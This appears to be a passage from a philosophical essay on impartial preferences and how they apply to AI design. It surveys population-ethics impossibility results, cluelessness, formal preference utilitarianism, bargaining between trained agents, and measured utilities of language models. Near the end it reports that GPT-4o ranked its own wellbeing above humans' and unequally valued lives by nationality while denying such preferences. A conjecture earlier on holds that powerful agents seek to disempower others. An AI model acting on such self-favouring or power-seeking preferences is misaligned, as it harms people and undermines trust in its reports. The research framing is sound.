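In the second example, each planet has its own supply of the substance and decides separately whether to bury it. For either planet alone, burying lowers the probability of every bad outcome, so it seems better whatever the other planet does. But if both planets bury theirs, and chance links the results as in the first example, just as many people suffer as if neither had. One could avoid this conflict by denying *separability*, the principle that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to it. An impartial agent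 might then need to know how people are faring throughout the universe before deciding what to do on one planet.

Russell's third problem is that impartiality makes it hard to avoid a principle he takes from Pascal, that any increase in the probability of an infinite good outweighs every finite gain. An agent that accepts this principle would give up a guaranteed utopia lasting a trillion trillion years for a one in a trillion trillion chance of a utopia that lasts forever. It would also ignore everything malaria nets do for people now if the nets had the slightest effect on the chance of an infinite good.

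Discounting solves all three problems. At 1 per cent a year, an endless utopia is worth only about 100 times its first year, so a tiny chance of it cannot outweigh everything else. In an example Russell takes from Parfit, discounting could let Cleopatra justify giving someone cancer today for the sake of an extra dessert. Russell suggests avoiding this by making the rate extremely small or leaving it vague. He isn't sure whether impartiality is true but thinks philosophers should take its rejection seriously.

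Even a tiny discount rate violates Anonymity in ordinary finite cases, because the ranking then depends on whether the earlier or the later of two people gets the greater welfare. That is a lot to give up to solve problems about infinite futures, though Russell notes that some of those problems also arise if the future is finite but of unknown length.

### Populations of different sizes

Permuting welfare levels never changes the number of people, so Anonymity does not determine whether (5, 5, 1) is better than (5, 5). The third person's life adds to total welfare but lowers the average from 5 to 3.67. Ranking by totals and ranking by averages therefore order the two outcomes differently, though both are impartial between the people who exist in either outcome.

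Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that several plausible conditions on such rankings are jointly inconsistent. The simplest of Eckersley's examples has four conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
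- *Dominance Addition*: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality Aversion*: if a few people are well off, we can add enough badly off people that an equal population of the same total size, with welfare only slightly above that of the badly off, would be at least as good.
- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations have the same size and the first is perfectly equal, the first is better if everyone in it has higher welfare than everyone in the second.

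Suppose that ten people at welfare 100 are the kind of population Quality requires, that welfare levels up to 3 count as very low, and that adding 1,000 people is enough for Inequality Aversion. A complete ranking must then contain a cycle.

| Population | Compared with | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 10 at 100 | at least as good | Dominance Addition |
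| 1,010 at 2 | 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | at least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 1,010 at 3 | 1,010 at 2 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 10 at 100 | 1,010 at 3 | at least as good | Quality |

By transitivity, the first three steps make the 1,010 people at welfare 3 better than the ten at 100, which contradicts the fourth.

Utilitarians who rank by total welfare reject Quality and accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a very happy one. Ranking by average welfare violates Dominance Addition, because adding the 1,000 people lowers the average from 100 to about 2. Both rankings can treat everyone in the outcomes impartially, so impartiality does not determine which condition to give up.

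### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, completely ordered objective. He thinks this applies to existing systems too. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already has to weigh some people's life span against others' quality of life or fertility. Learning the objective from human feedback would not remove the conflict if the system still ended up with a complete ranking.

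He proposes two ways to build uncertainty into an AI's objective. The system could leave some outcomes unranked, but it would have to do this for at least two of the pairs in the table. If it left only the last pair unranked, the other three comparisons would still determine how that pair ranks. Alternatively, it could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each of these rankings must violate at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a 1 in 4 or greater probability of being violated.

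The simplest reply is to accept a conclusion that seemed unacceptable. Michael Huemer, for example, defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about it. This argument is better than the impossibility result alone, because ranking by total welfare is consistent. The theorem shows that a single utility function has to violate one of the four conditions, but it doesn't show that an AI can't have such a function.

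Uncertainty also doesn't necessarily prevent a single utility function. An AI with probabilities for several moral theories could maximise expected value across them, which would give it one complete ranking. But it would need to compare how much is at stake according to each theory, a problem much like comparing Bill's utilities with Phil's. If the AI instead leaves outcomes unranked, it needs some other way to choose. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option, but admits that none of these is ideal.

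He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will not do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. But an agent that is unsure which of two goals is right might still want power because power would help with both.

### Consequences that nobody foresees

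Even with a complete ranking of outcomes, an agent needs some idea of which outcomes its actions will lead to. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our ignorance of consequences is so severe that impartial altruism cannot justify preferring any action to another. His summary of the argument, *Cluelessness* (2026), has three premises:

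1. To justify preferring an action on impartial altruistic grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh all possible consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and a precise best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse, partly because we have not even thought of many of them.

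DiGiovanni represents this ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hostile AI might either destroy everything people value or leave humans with 1 per cent of the reachable universe. If we have no good reason to choose between an 80 per cent and a 20 per cent probability for the first outcome, we keep both distributions. If the first outcome is worth 0 and the second 10, the expected value is 2 under one distribution and 8 under the other. On DiGiovanni's rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. An alternative worth 5 for certain is therefore neither better nor worse than this gamble, nor exactly as good.

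He applies this rule to research on controlling AI systems. Such research might prevent AI systems from disempowering humans, but it might also make companies complacent. For illustration, he estimates that it could change the probability of disempowerment by anything from a reduction of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1. He says he made these numbers up, because his point is that we have no grounds for more precise ones.

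DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the consequences we have not thought of are good or bad overall is no reason to assume that they cancel out exactly. The considerations that occur to us may be a biased sample, for example because we like to think that our projects help. His conclusion leaves other values intact, so someone may still have reason to be honest or compassionate even if she cannot tell whether this makes the universe better overall.

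### Replies to DiGiovanni

One critic calls the premise about expected value unmotivated, because impartiality does not obviously require anyone to consider every possible consequence. We call a judge impartial if she is competent, diligent and unbiased, even though she ignores most of the distant effects of her rulings. Anonymity does not require anyone to consider every possible consequence either.

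DiGiovanni could answer that an altruist who ignores effects on distant people gives those people's good no weight, which is incompatible with positive impartiality. But Anonymity and Strong Pareto only rank outcomes, so DiGiovanni's first premise goes beyond them and needs a separate defence, as does a rule that sets unforeseen effects aside.

His rule also leaves preferences incomplete, which may allow someone to exploit them. Suppose an agent slightly prefers A to A−, but cannot rank either against B. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. This "money pump" is equally a problem for the unranked outcomes Eckersley recommends. *Cluelessness* responds that the objection assumes earlier choices should not affect later ones, and that this assumption is less plausible than the argument's first premise. An agent that remembers giving up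 A can refuse A−.

In 2026 an online forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It attracted 76 essays, and the winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that DiGiovanni's own approach justifies some preferences (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). For example, suppose three actions have the following expected values under two distributions.

| Action | First distribution | Second distribution |
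|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B is better than C under both distributions, but tossing a coin to choose between them is, so we can justify preferring the toss to C. This refutes the claim that no such preference is ever justified, provided we can identify actions like C in practice. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that we can identify them. He also thought that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an action that may look terrible under the others.

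Magnus Vinding objected that a single probability distribution can overturn a verdict that all the others support. He proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an action. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of half their widths. If A's range is 2 to 10 and B's is 1 to 5, the midpoints are 6 and 3, and A is better to degree 3/(4 + 2) = 0.5. Clifton replied that the ends of these ranges are too vague to support such calculations.

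A third essay defended a form of *bracketing*. Under this rule, we set aside the people for whom we cannot tell which action is better, and prefer an action if it is better for some of the others and worse for none. The rule need not favour anybody by name, but it gives most influence to people whose lives we can predict. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, thought the essay made bracketing more plausible, but still doubted that it would guide many choices. For example, a donation to a malaria charity seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

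## Designing an artificial agent with impartial preferences

Philosophers can leave questions about impartiality open, but an artificial agent will act on some answer to them, whether or not its designer chose that answer deliberately. Suppose an AI system divides a region's water between a town, some farms and a wetland. Its designer has to specify:

- *who counts*, which may be only the residents, or also future residents and the birds in the wetland
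- *what their good consists in*, such as getting what they want or feeling happy
- *how to compare* one individual's good with another's
- *how to combine* everyone's good into one ranking, for example by adding it up or by putting the worst off first.

Anonymity and Strong Pareto restrict only the last choice. Applying Anonymity requires a list of individuals and a common scale for their welfare, so the designer must already have made the first three choices.

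Economists usually take the first two choices as given, because their models start with a list of people who each have a utility function. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) objects that this separates agents from the physical world. Players in game theory stand outside the game with goals fixed in advance, whereas real animals are part of the world and their preferences result from processes in their bodies. Oesterheld therefore tries to derive which objects have preferences, and what those preferences are, from a purely physical description of the world.

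### A world of cells

Oesterheld models the world as a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells that each have one of a few possible values and change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, the cells form a grid and are either on or off. It is hard to tell from such a grid which patterns are agents, let alone what they want.

The formalisation uses three ideas. A *world state* gives the value of every cell at one time step. A *history*, $h$, is the whole sequence of world states. A *structure* is any finite set of cells and their values, and $str@i$ means that the structure $str$ exists at time step $i$. A structure could be an animal, a rock or an arbitrary patch of cells.

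Preferences in this model are over entire histories, so a utility function $u$ assigns a number to each possible history. The next task is to find which utility function, if any, belongs to a given structure.

### Inferring what a structure wants

If we found a strange organism, we could put it in different environments and watch what it does. If some quantity always increased, increasing it might be one of the organism's goals. But entropy increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so we can infer little about the organism's goals from an increase in entropy. We should also be suspicious of a very complicated goal that fits everything the organism does.

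Oesterheld captures these ideas with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that $u$ is the structure's utility function. On the right, $P(u)$ is the plausibility of $u$ before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving lower probabilities to utility functions that take longer to describe in a programming language, as in Ray Solomonoff's formal version of Occam's razor. $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose this structure at time step $i$. Dividing by $P(str@i)$ makes the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1.

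This being is imaginary. Oesterheld accepts that a physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intentions" behind it. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as if it were rational and ask which goals would explain it.

For example, suppose we consider only two utility functions for a small structure. One favours histories in which the surrounding region is warm, and has a prior probability of 0.1. The other assigns the same utility to every history, and has a prior probability of 0.9. If a hundred structures could occupy these cells, a being who doesn't care what happens chooses each with probability 0.01.

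If our structure is one of two that heat the region equally well, a being who wants warmth chooses it with probability 0.5. The probability that the structure "wants" warmth is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85.$$

If fifty structures would heat the region equally well, 0.5 falls to 0.02 and the result falls to about 0.18. When many other structures would serve a goal just as well, we have less reason to attribute the goal to this one. This is why we would not say that a rock wants entropy to increase.

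### Adding up every structure

A structure's welfare is the average utility of the actual history, weighted by these probabilities:

$$U_{str@i} = \sum_{u} P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

If the actual history has utility 10 for a being who wants warmth and 0 for one who doesn't care, the heater's welfare is about 8.5 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of all structures at all time steps:

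$$W(h) = \sum_{i} \sum_{str} U_{str@i}.$$

The inner sum covers every structure that exists at time step $i$, so the formula needs no separate list of who counts. A preference utilitarian should try to bring about the history with the highest $W(h)$. The sum includes rocks, but they should almost certainly have constant utility functions, which don't affect decisions. Other preference utilitarians usually limit moral concern to beings that are alive, conscious or persons, but Oesterheld thinks these properties are very hard to define in physical terms. His formula applies the same test to every structure and treats being goal-directed as a matter of degree.

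Oesterheld acknowledges that his approach does not solve the problem of interpersonal comparison. He sets the problem aside, though he mentions that utilities between 0 and 1 would allow normalisation. The designer's choice of zero point also affects how the system compares populations of different sizes. For example, adding 10 to an agent's utility for every history does not change its preferences, but it makes creating more such agents look better.

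Treating every structure alike also does not guarantee that each individual counts once. The formula counts an agent's preferences about the whole history once for every time step in which the agent exists. If one of two otherwise similar agents lives twice as long as the other, the longer-lived agent's preferences have about twice the influence. Overlapping structures cause further double counting. The cells that make up Ann are one structure, and the same cells plus her teacup are another. If the teacup makes no difference to how well the structure would serve any goal, Bayes' theorem gives the larger structure the same probable preferences, so the formula counts Ann's preferences again. We could prevent this by counting only whole individuals, but then we would need the list of individuals that the formula was meant to replace.

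Nobody could compute the sum in practice, because it ranges over all possible utility functions and Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. Applying the sum to our world would also require translating it into real physics and knowing the position of every particle. If the sum has infinitely many terms, it may have no finite value, or its value may depend on the order in which we add them. Oesterheld suggests adding up the differences between two histories instead, much as Goodman and Lederman do with welfare, but this does not always work either.

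The formula is still partly unspecified, since calculating $P(str@i \mid u)$ requires knowing what a rational being would choose, which decision theorists disagree about. Oesterheld also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum. We can't easily check whether they do, because we cannot compute the sum. The formalisation is therefore far from usable by engineers, but it shows how much a designer leaves unspecified by telling a machine to satisfy everyone's preferences equally.

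### From preferences to believed satisfaction

On this first version, events can affect someone's welfare even if she never hears about them. Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* proposes that an agent's welfare depends instead on how far it *believes* its preferences to be satisfied. For an agent $a$ at time step $i$, the new formula is

$$H_{a@i} = \sum_{u} P(u \mid a@i)\;\mathrm{E}[\,u(h) \mid a\,].$$

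The formula replaces the actual utility $u(h)$ with an expected utility given only the agent's physical state. In Oesterheld's example, Anna's main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books, studied statistics and visited the Arctic, and her brain has stored traces of all this. If these traces suggest that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts Anna as unhappy, whatever the environment's actual state.

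The formula assumes that people believe whatever their physical state gives them reason to believe, which is often false. Suppose Bob knows the accident rate in his region and could work out from it that he has a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash next year. But he thinks he is a better driver than most people and puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent, so he is happier than the formula implies. Oesterheld thinks it might be better to look at the algorithm a brain carries out, but it is difficult to say which algorithm a physical system carries out.

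The formula also gives old beliefs the same weight as new ones, but winning the lottery seems to make people much happier at first than years later. Looking only at recent changes in belief would help, but we would have to specify when two physical structures are the same person at different times.

Oesterheld's two versions can recommend opposite actions. Suppose an AI can either clean up a remote river that Anna will never hear about or fill her newspapers with false reports of clean rivers. The first version favours the cleanup, while the second favours the false reports, as long as such deception is rare enough that Anna's memories remain good evidence of clean rivers. Both versions treat Anna and Bob alike, so requiring impartiality does not help the designer choose between them.

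### What an altruist owes a paperclip maximiser

The agent that cares only about paperclips, used earlier as an example of a judge who is indifferent to people, also raises a puzzle as a possible beneficiary. Suppose this agent, Clippy, would still want only paperclips after any amount of reflection. What would an impartial altruist do for it?

One answer is that Clippy's good is whatever it wants overall, so we should make paperclips for it. Another is that we should help everyone get what is actually good for them, such as happiness or friendship. We would then offer Clippy things it doesn't care about, and might decide that it has no welfare at all.

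The second answer has an uncomfortable consequence for people too. Suppose we can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Bob cares mostly about Sally's pleasure, and both of them want Sally to have the nine. An altruist who identifies welfare with pleasure chooses five each, because the total is higher, and annoys them both. He could say he knows better than they do what is good for them, but if there are no facts about what is good for people beyond what they would want on reflection, he is just giving them what *he* wants them to have.

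The first answer avoids this kind of paternalism by accepting preferences without judging them, but it becomes implausible when there are many paperclip maximisers. If enough of them lived in distant galaxies, we would have to stop saving lives and build paperclip factories, even if they never learned about the factories. Enough distant sadists could justify torturing someone in a desert they would never see. We could refuse to count sadistic preferences, but we would then be deciding which preferences deserve satisfaction, as the second answer does.

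It is also unclear whether Clippy has to be conscious for its preferences to count. Most of us might feel some sympathy for a robot that consciously wants more paperclips, and much less for unconscious software that efficiently turns metal into paperclips. But if preferences matter simply because someone has them, it is hard to see why consciousness should make a difference. It makes no difference in Oesterheld's first version, because Clippy's structure is unusually well suited to one simple goal and the formula would therefore readily ascribe that goal to it.

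Clippy might prefer not to be built, if building it uses up metal that would otherwise become more paperclips than it could ever make. If the preferences of beings who never exist also count, an altruist has to consider every possible goal, since some possible agent has it.

It seems reasonable to prefer the second answer and accept some paternalism. An agent that is equally willing to bring happiness to anyone capable of it is impartial, even though Clippy gains nothing from this. An agent that makes paperclips for Clippy and gives equal weight to fulfilling everyone else's wishes is also impartial. The two agents differ in what they count as welfare, and we can apply Anonymity only after we have decided what welfare is.

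We may also have reasons to cooperate with Clippy that don't depend on altruism. If Clippy controls resources we need, both sides could gain from a trade.

### Machines with different welfare functions

A trade can fail even when both sides want to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) considers companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. The systems face a *bargaining problem* if several agreements would benefit both sides, the sides prefer different ones, and none can be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

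Each system could use a welfare function to choose a fair agreement. Stastny and colleagues call a welfare function impartial if swapping the players does not change its value, which is what Anonymity requires. The following example has three possible agreements, and both players get 0 if they do not agree.

| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| (7, 4) | 11 | 28 | 4 |
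| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Chosen agreement | (10, 2) | (7, 4) | (5, 5) |

The sum, the product and the minimum all treat the players symmetrically, but each selects a different agreement. Allowing lotteries over the three agreements would not change these choices. If one machine will accept only the agreement with the highest sum and the other only the one with the highest minimum, both players get nothing, even though both would gain from any of the three agreements.

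Impartiality excludes some agreements. Stastny and colleagues give the example of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where no impartial welfare function would favour (1, 11). By Anonymity, (1, 11) is exactly as good as (11, 1), and by Strong Pareto, (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) because both numbers are higher. No agreement in the table is better than another in this way.

The product has the advantage of needing no interpersonal comparison. Suppose we measure the second player's payoffs in units a tenth of the size, so that the agreements become (10, 20), (7, 40) and (5, 50). The product still selects the middle agreement, but the sum now selects the last instead of the first, and the minimum selects the first instead of the last.

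However, the product depends on what each player would get without an agreement. The general formula, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the players' *gains* over these fallback payoffs. If the first player could get 5 without an agreement and the second 0, the products are 5 × 2 = 10, 2 × 4 = 8 and 0 × 5 = 0, so the formula now selects (10, 2). It would favor the second player in the same way if she had the better fallback, and in that sense it is symmetric. But a designer who wanted everyone's good to count equally might not accept a formula that favors whoever would do better without an agreement.

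### Testing disagreement between trained agents

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and on bargaining problems. In one bargaining problem, the players earn (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. Coordinating on Bach maximises the total payoff, while coordinating on Stravinsky maximises the lower of the two payoffs. Letting a fair coin toss that both players can see decide between them gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs.

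Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat. They followed a policy that maximised a given welfare function and switched to punishing the other player when they detected that it was defecting. Others used an algorithm that took into account how the other player learns but was not given a welfare function.

When there was one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually still cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function and much worse with partners that had a different one. In a coin-collecting game, some agents punished partners that followed a different impartial welfare function, because they mistook this for defection.

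To reduce such failures, the researchers gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing a partner, an agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, the agent chooses again from its own set. With this change, coordination in the Bach or Stravinsky game failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. In the example with three agreements, a machine that accepts the sum or the product could agree on (7, 4) with one that accepts the product or the minimum.

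This flexibility makes agents easier to exploit. A machine that accepts either the sum or the minimum will end up with (5, 5) if its partner accepts only the minimum. The second player's company therefore has a selfish reason to train its machine to insist on the minimum, and the first player's company has one to train its machine to insist on the sum. Both machines would have symmetric welfare functions, so inspecting the functions alone would not reveal that the companies had chosen them out of self-interest.

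The experiments also assume that the agents know each other's rewards, but real companies might misrepresent what they want. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about principles for choosing an agreement. That might help, but the agents could disagree about how to deliberate, because a company could prefer whichever procedure tends to favour it.

### Agreed norms instead of one welfare function

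Some researchers oppose giving AI systems a utility function for everyone's good. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, alignment researchers often appeal to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to argue that AI should satisfy humanity's combined preferences. The paper objects that finding the best outcome for everyone would be computationally intractable. It also considers the project politically infeasible, because any company able to build an impartially benevolent AI must satisfy its investors and obey its home government. The paper argues that a project meant to serve everyone would be more likely to concentrate power and impose its creators' values.

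The paper also questions whether developers should give equal weight to the judgements they collect from people. If most of the people who rate a system's outputs don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, giving every rating equal weight will train the system to discriminate. It may be better to give more weight to the people the outputs could harm.

The proposed alternative is *contractualist*, meaning that it bases norms on agreement. The people affected would negotiate norms for many AI systems, each with its own role. A personal assistant would serve its user's interests but refuse to harm others, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. The assistant would be partial to its user in everyday choices. Any impartiality would lie in how people choose the rules, as in Barry's second-order impartiality.

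An agreement might count as fair if it leaves everyone better off than a fair starting position would, or if people can justify it to each other on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. The paper leans towards the second, more demanding view.

People with conflicting values may not reach any agreement, let alone a fair one. The paper offers several replies:

- Designers could use norms that people *would* agree to, without waiting for actual negotiations.
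- If a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own.
- If it could seriously harm outsiders, people may still agree on minimal safety standards.
- Agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible outcomes.

The last two replies are fairly convincing, since people with very different ideas of a good life can still agree that an AI should not help anyone build a bomb. Hypothetical agreement is more problematic, because a designer needs a theory of fair bargaining to know whether the parties would choose (10, 2), (7, 4) or (5, 5), and the three welfare functions were rival theories of this. Animals and future people also cannot negotiate, so someone has to decide whether and how to represent them. Contractualists therefore still have to decide who counts and how to combine their interests, although contractualism has the advantage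 of letting people answer these questions differently for different systems.

### Agents that reach moral views by reflection

A designer could instead build an agent that works out for itself what matters. The designer would give it an initial evaluation of possible states of the world. By acting, the agent would learn how the world works and how to reason, and it could then apply this reasoning to the evaluation. For instance, developers could tell a language model which *loss function*, or measure of error, they used to train it, and ask which one would make its outputs more ethical. They could then use the answer to train a new model and repeat the process.

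We may be wrong about morality, which is one reason to design an agent that reflects on its values instead of simply adopting ours. A machine built five hundred years ago to follow its makers' values might have approved of witch-hunts, whereas a reflective one might have come to reject them. People from different cultures who think about what matters often conclude that suffering is bad, which gives some reason to hope that reflection leads to better values. An agent that has its own reasons for behaving well might also be harder to misuse than one that follows whatever instructions it receives.

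But people already have empathy and other dispositions when they begin to reflect, and artificial agents may lack these. Clippy could reason flawlessly about how to make paperclips and never find a reason to care about anyone's suffering. Some people with little empathy learn a great deal about what others value and use that knowledge to manipulate them. So the initial evaluation may largely determine the agent's final preferences, and a designer who starts with a language model inherits whatever preferences that model already has.

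A defender of this design can answer that researchers could test empirically how far agents with different starting points would come to agree, by varying the initial evaluations and the environments and comparing the results. They could also restrict a reflective agent to answering questions, so that it would not act on its conclusions.

These experiments would be worthwhile, but agreement between agents would not show that their conclusions are impartial. Sidgwick and Nagel both reflected carefully on the point of view of the Universe and disagreed about whether it should govern a person's choices. After similar reflection, an agent might conclude that it may favour its own kind, and we would have to judge whether it was right. The example of witch-hunts does not help us judge, because it persuades us only if we already know that witch-hunts were wrong.

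### An artificial spectator

A more modest proposal is to use AI as an adviser. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) starts from three criticisms of Smith's spectator: it shares the biases of the society a person grew up in, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and we cannot tell in advance whether its verdicts are justified.

Tomczak thinks AI could help with the first two. A model trained on the experiences of many societies could draw on a wider range of circumstances than anyone encounters in a lifetime, and we know how to ask a machine a question. He also imagines that a decision-making AI could consult several artificial spectators, each specialising in one kind of ethical problem.

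He concedes that a system that has information only about our own society might reinforce our prejudices instead of correcting them. Even if it could explain its verdicts, we might be unable to tell whether its judgement or our conscience was better justified. He also argues that a spectator must understand emotions to have true sympathy, and that existing machine learning models fall far short of such understanding.

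The objection about sympathy seems weaker if the machine only gives advice. Mongin distinguished understanding another person's situation from caring about it, and an adviser mainly needs the understanding. The machine could show a manager how a dismissal would look to the employee's family without feeling anything for them. Tomczak likewise wants the machine to complement human judgement and leaves the responsibility with people. This is a sensible limit, but the machine's advice will then do little good if its user doesn't care about other people.

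A machine that faithfully imitated Smith's spectator would also lack impartial preferences over outcomes. Smith's spectator approves of a father who grieves more for his own son than for a stranger's, so the machine would sometimes advise people to be partial. Someone who wanted an adviser that weighs everyone's good equally would have to replace Smith's idea of fitting feelings with a utility function, and would then face the same four choices as the designer of the water system.

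## How impartial the preferences of language models are

Anyone building an artificial adviser today would probably start with a *language model*, a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of human writing. Developers do not write down a utility function for such a model, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in different countries very unequally.

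### From pairwise choices to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, according to a revised version of the paper published later in 2025. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers needed only about 9,000 because they concentrated on pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

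A model may choose x over y in 15 of 20 answers and y over x in the other five. To allow for this, the researchers used an idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. They assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

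where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50 per cent and 1 into about 84 per cent. For example, if $x$ and $y$ have average utilities of 1 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 73 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until these predictions fit the answers as closely as possible.

The fitting procedure produces utilities even for a model that answers at random, so the researchers tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on these pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. The fit was generally better for more capable models. This is good evidence that GPT-4o answers questions of this form consistently, but weaker evidence that it has a single utility function for all purposes. Models are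 sensitive to how a question is framed, and critics argue that one can construct questions on which they violate transitivity.

Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes also hides whether it is indifferent between them or considers them incomparable. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, looks indifferent because it chooses each outcome half the time when averaged over both orders. A model that considers the outcomes incomparable has no way to say so. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an agent that satisfies Anonymity from one that has no favourites but leaves some outcomes unranked.

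### Calculating an exchange rate between lives

To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that differ in how many people benefit and who they are. They estimated the utility of each outcome as before and then fitted a curve for each group $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $a_X$ is how quickly utility rises with that number, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life. The logarithm means that going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

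The exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that the model ranks equally with one life in another. If $a_X$ is 0.5 for both Americans and Japanese people, and one Japanese life has 1.15 more utility than one American life, the model ranks ten American lives equally with one Japanese life, because $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$.

If the curves have different slopes, the rate depends on the number of lives. If the slope for Japanese lives were raised to 0.6, one Japanese life would still be worth ten American ones, but 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 2,500 American ones, or 25 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure for each pair of groups.

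Logarithmic utility does not by itself make a model partial. An agent whose utility was the logarithm of the total number of people saved would value each additional life less than the last, but its exchange rate between lives in any two groups would be 1.

A rate other than 1 is evidence against negative impartiality, because it suggests the model would rank an outcome differently if an American and a Japanese person swapped places. The curves also test one part of positive impartiality. If utility rises with the number of lives in every group, the model gives each group's lives some positive weight, even if the weights are unequal.

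### The rates for GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would also trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

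Unequal rates could reflect assumptions about how much each person gains from being saved. Nigerians are on average much younger than Japanese people, so saving a Nigerian might save more years of life. But differences in age and life expectancy are far too small to explain a tenfold difference in the rates between Japan and the United States.

The researchers also compared how GPT-4o ranked the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of some well-known people, including Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

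These questions used "You" for GPT-4o and "an AI agent developed by OpenAI" for the other agent. GPT-4o fits both descriptions but gave much more weight to the first. That looks like an agent-relative preference, similar to a father's preference for "my child". However, it isn't clear what a healthy year of life would be for a language model, and GPT-4o may have answered as a human reader would if asked about "you".

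Some of the rates for individuals are also too extreme to take literally. One bar in the researchers' chart shows a rate of $6.4 \times 10^{21}$, although the quantities they plot range from about a tenth of a year to ten years. If utility hardly rises with the number of years, the fitted curve must be extended far beyond the quantities in the questions before it reaches the same utility as another person's curve. The exact value of such a rate means almost nothing, but it does show that the model responded very little to the amount of benefit, which may be a failure of positive concern.

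### What the questions measure

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper's description of these results is misleading. The claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life sounds like a prediction about how it would advise an army or divide a charity's budget. But Mazeika and colleagues only asked it for one-letter answers about which state of the world it preferred, fitted curves to the answers and calculated where the curves met.

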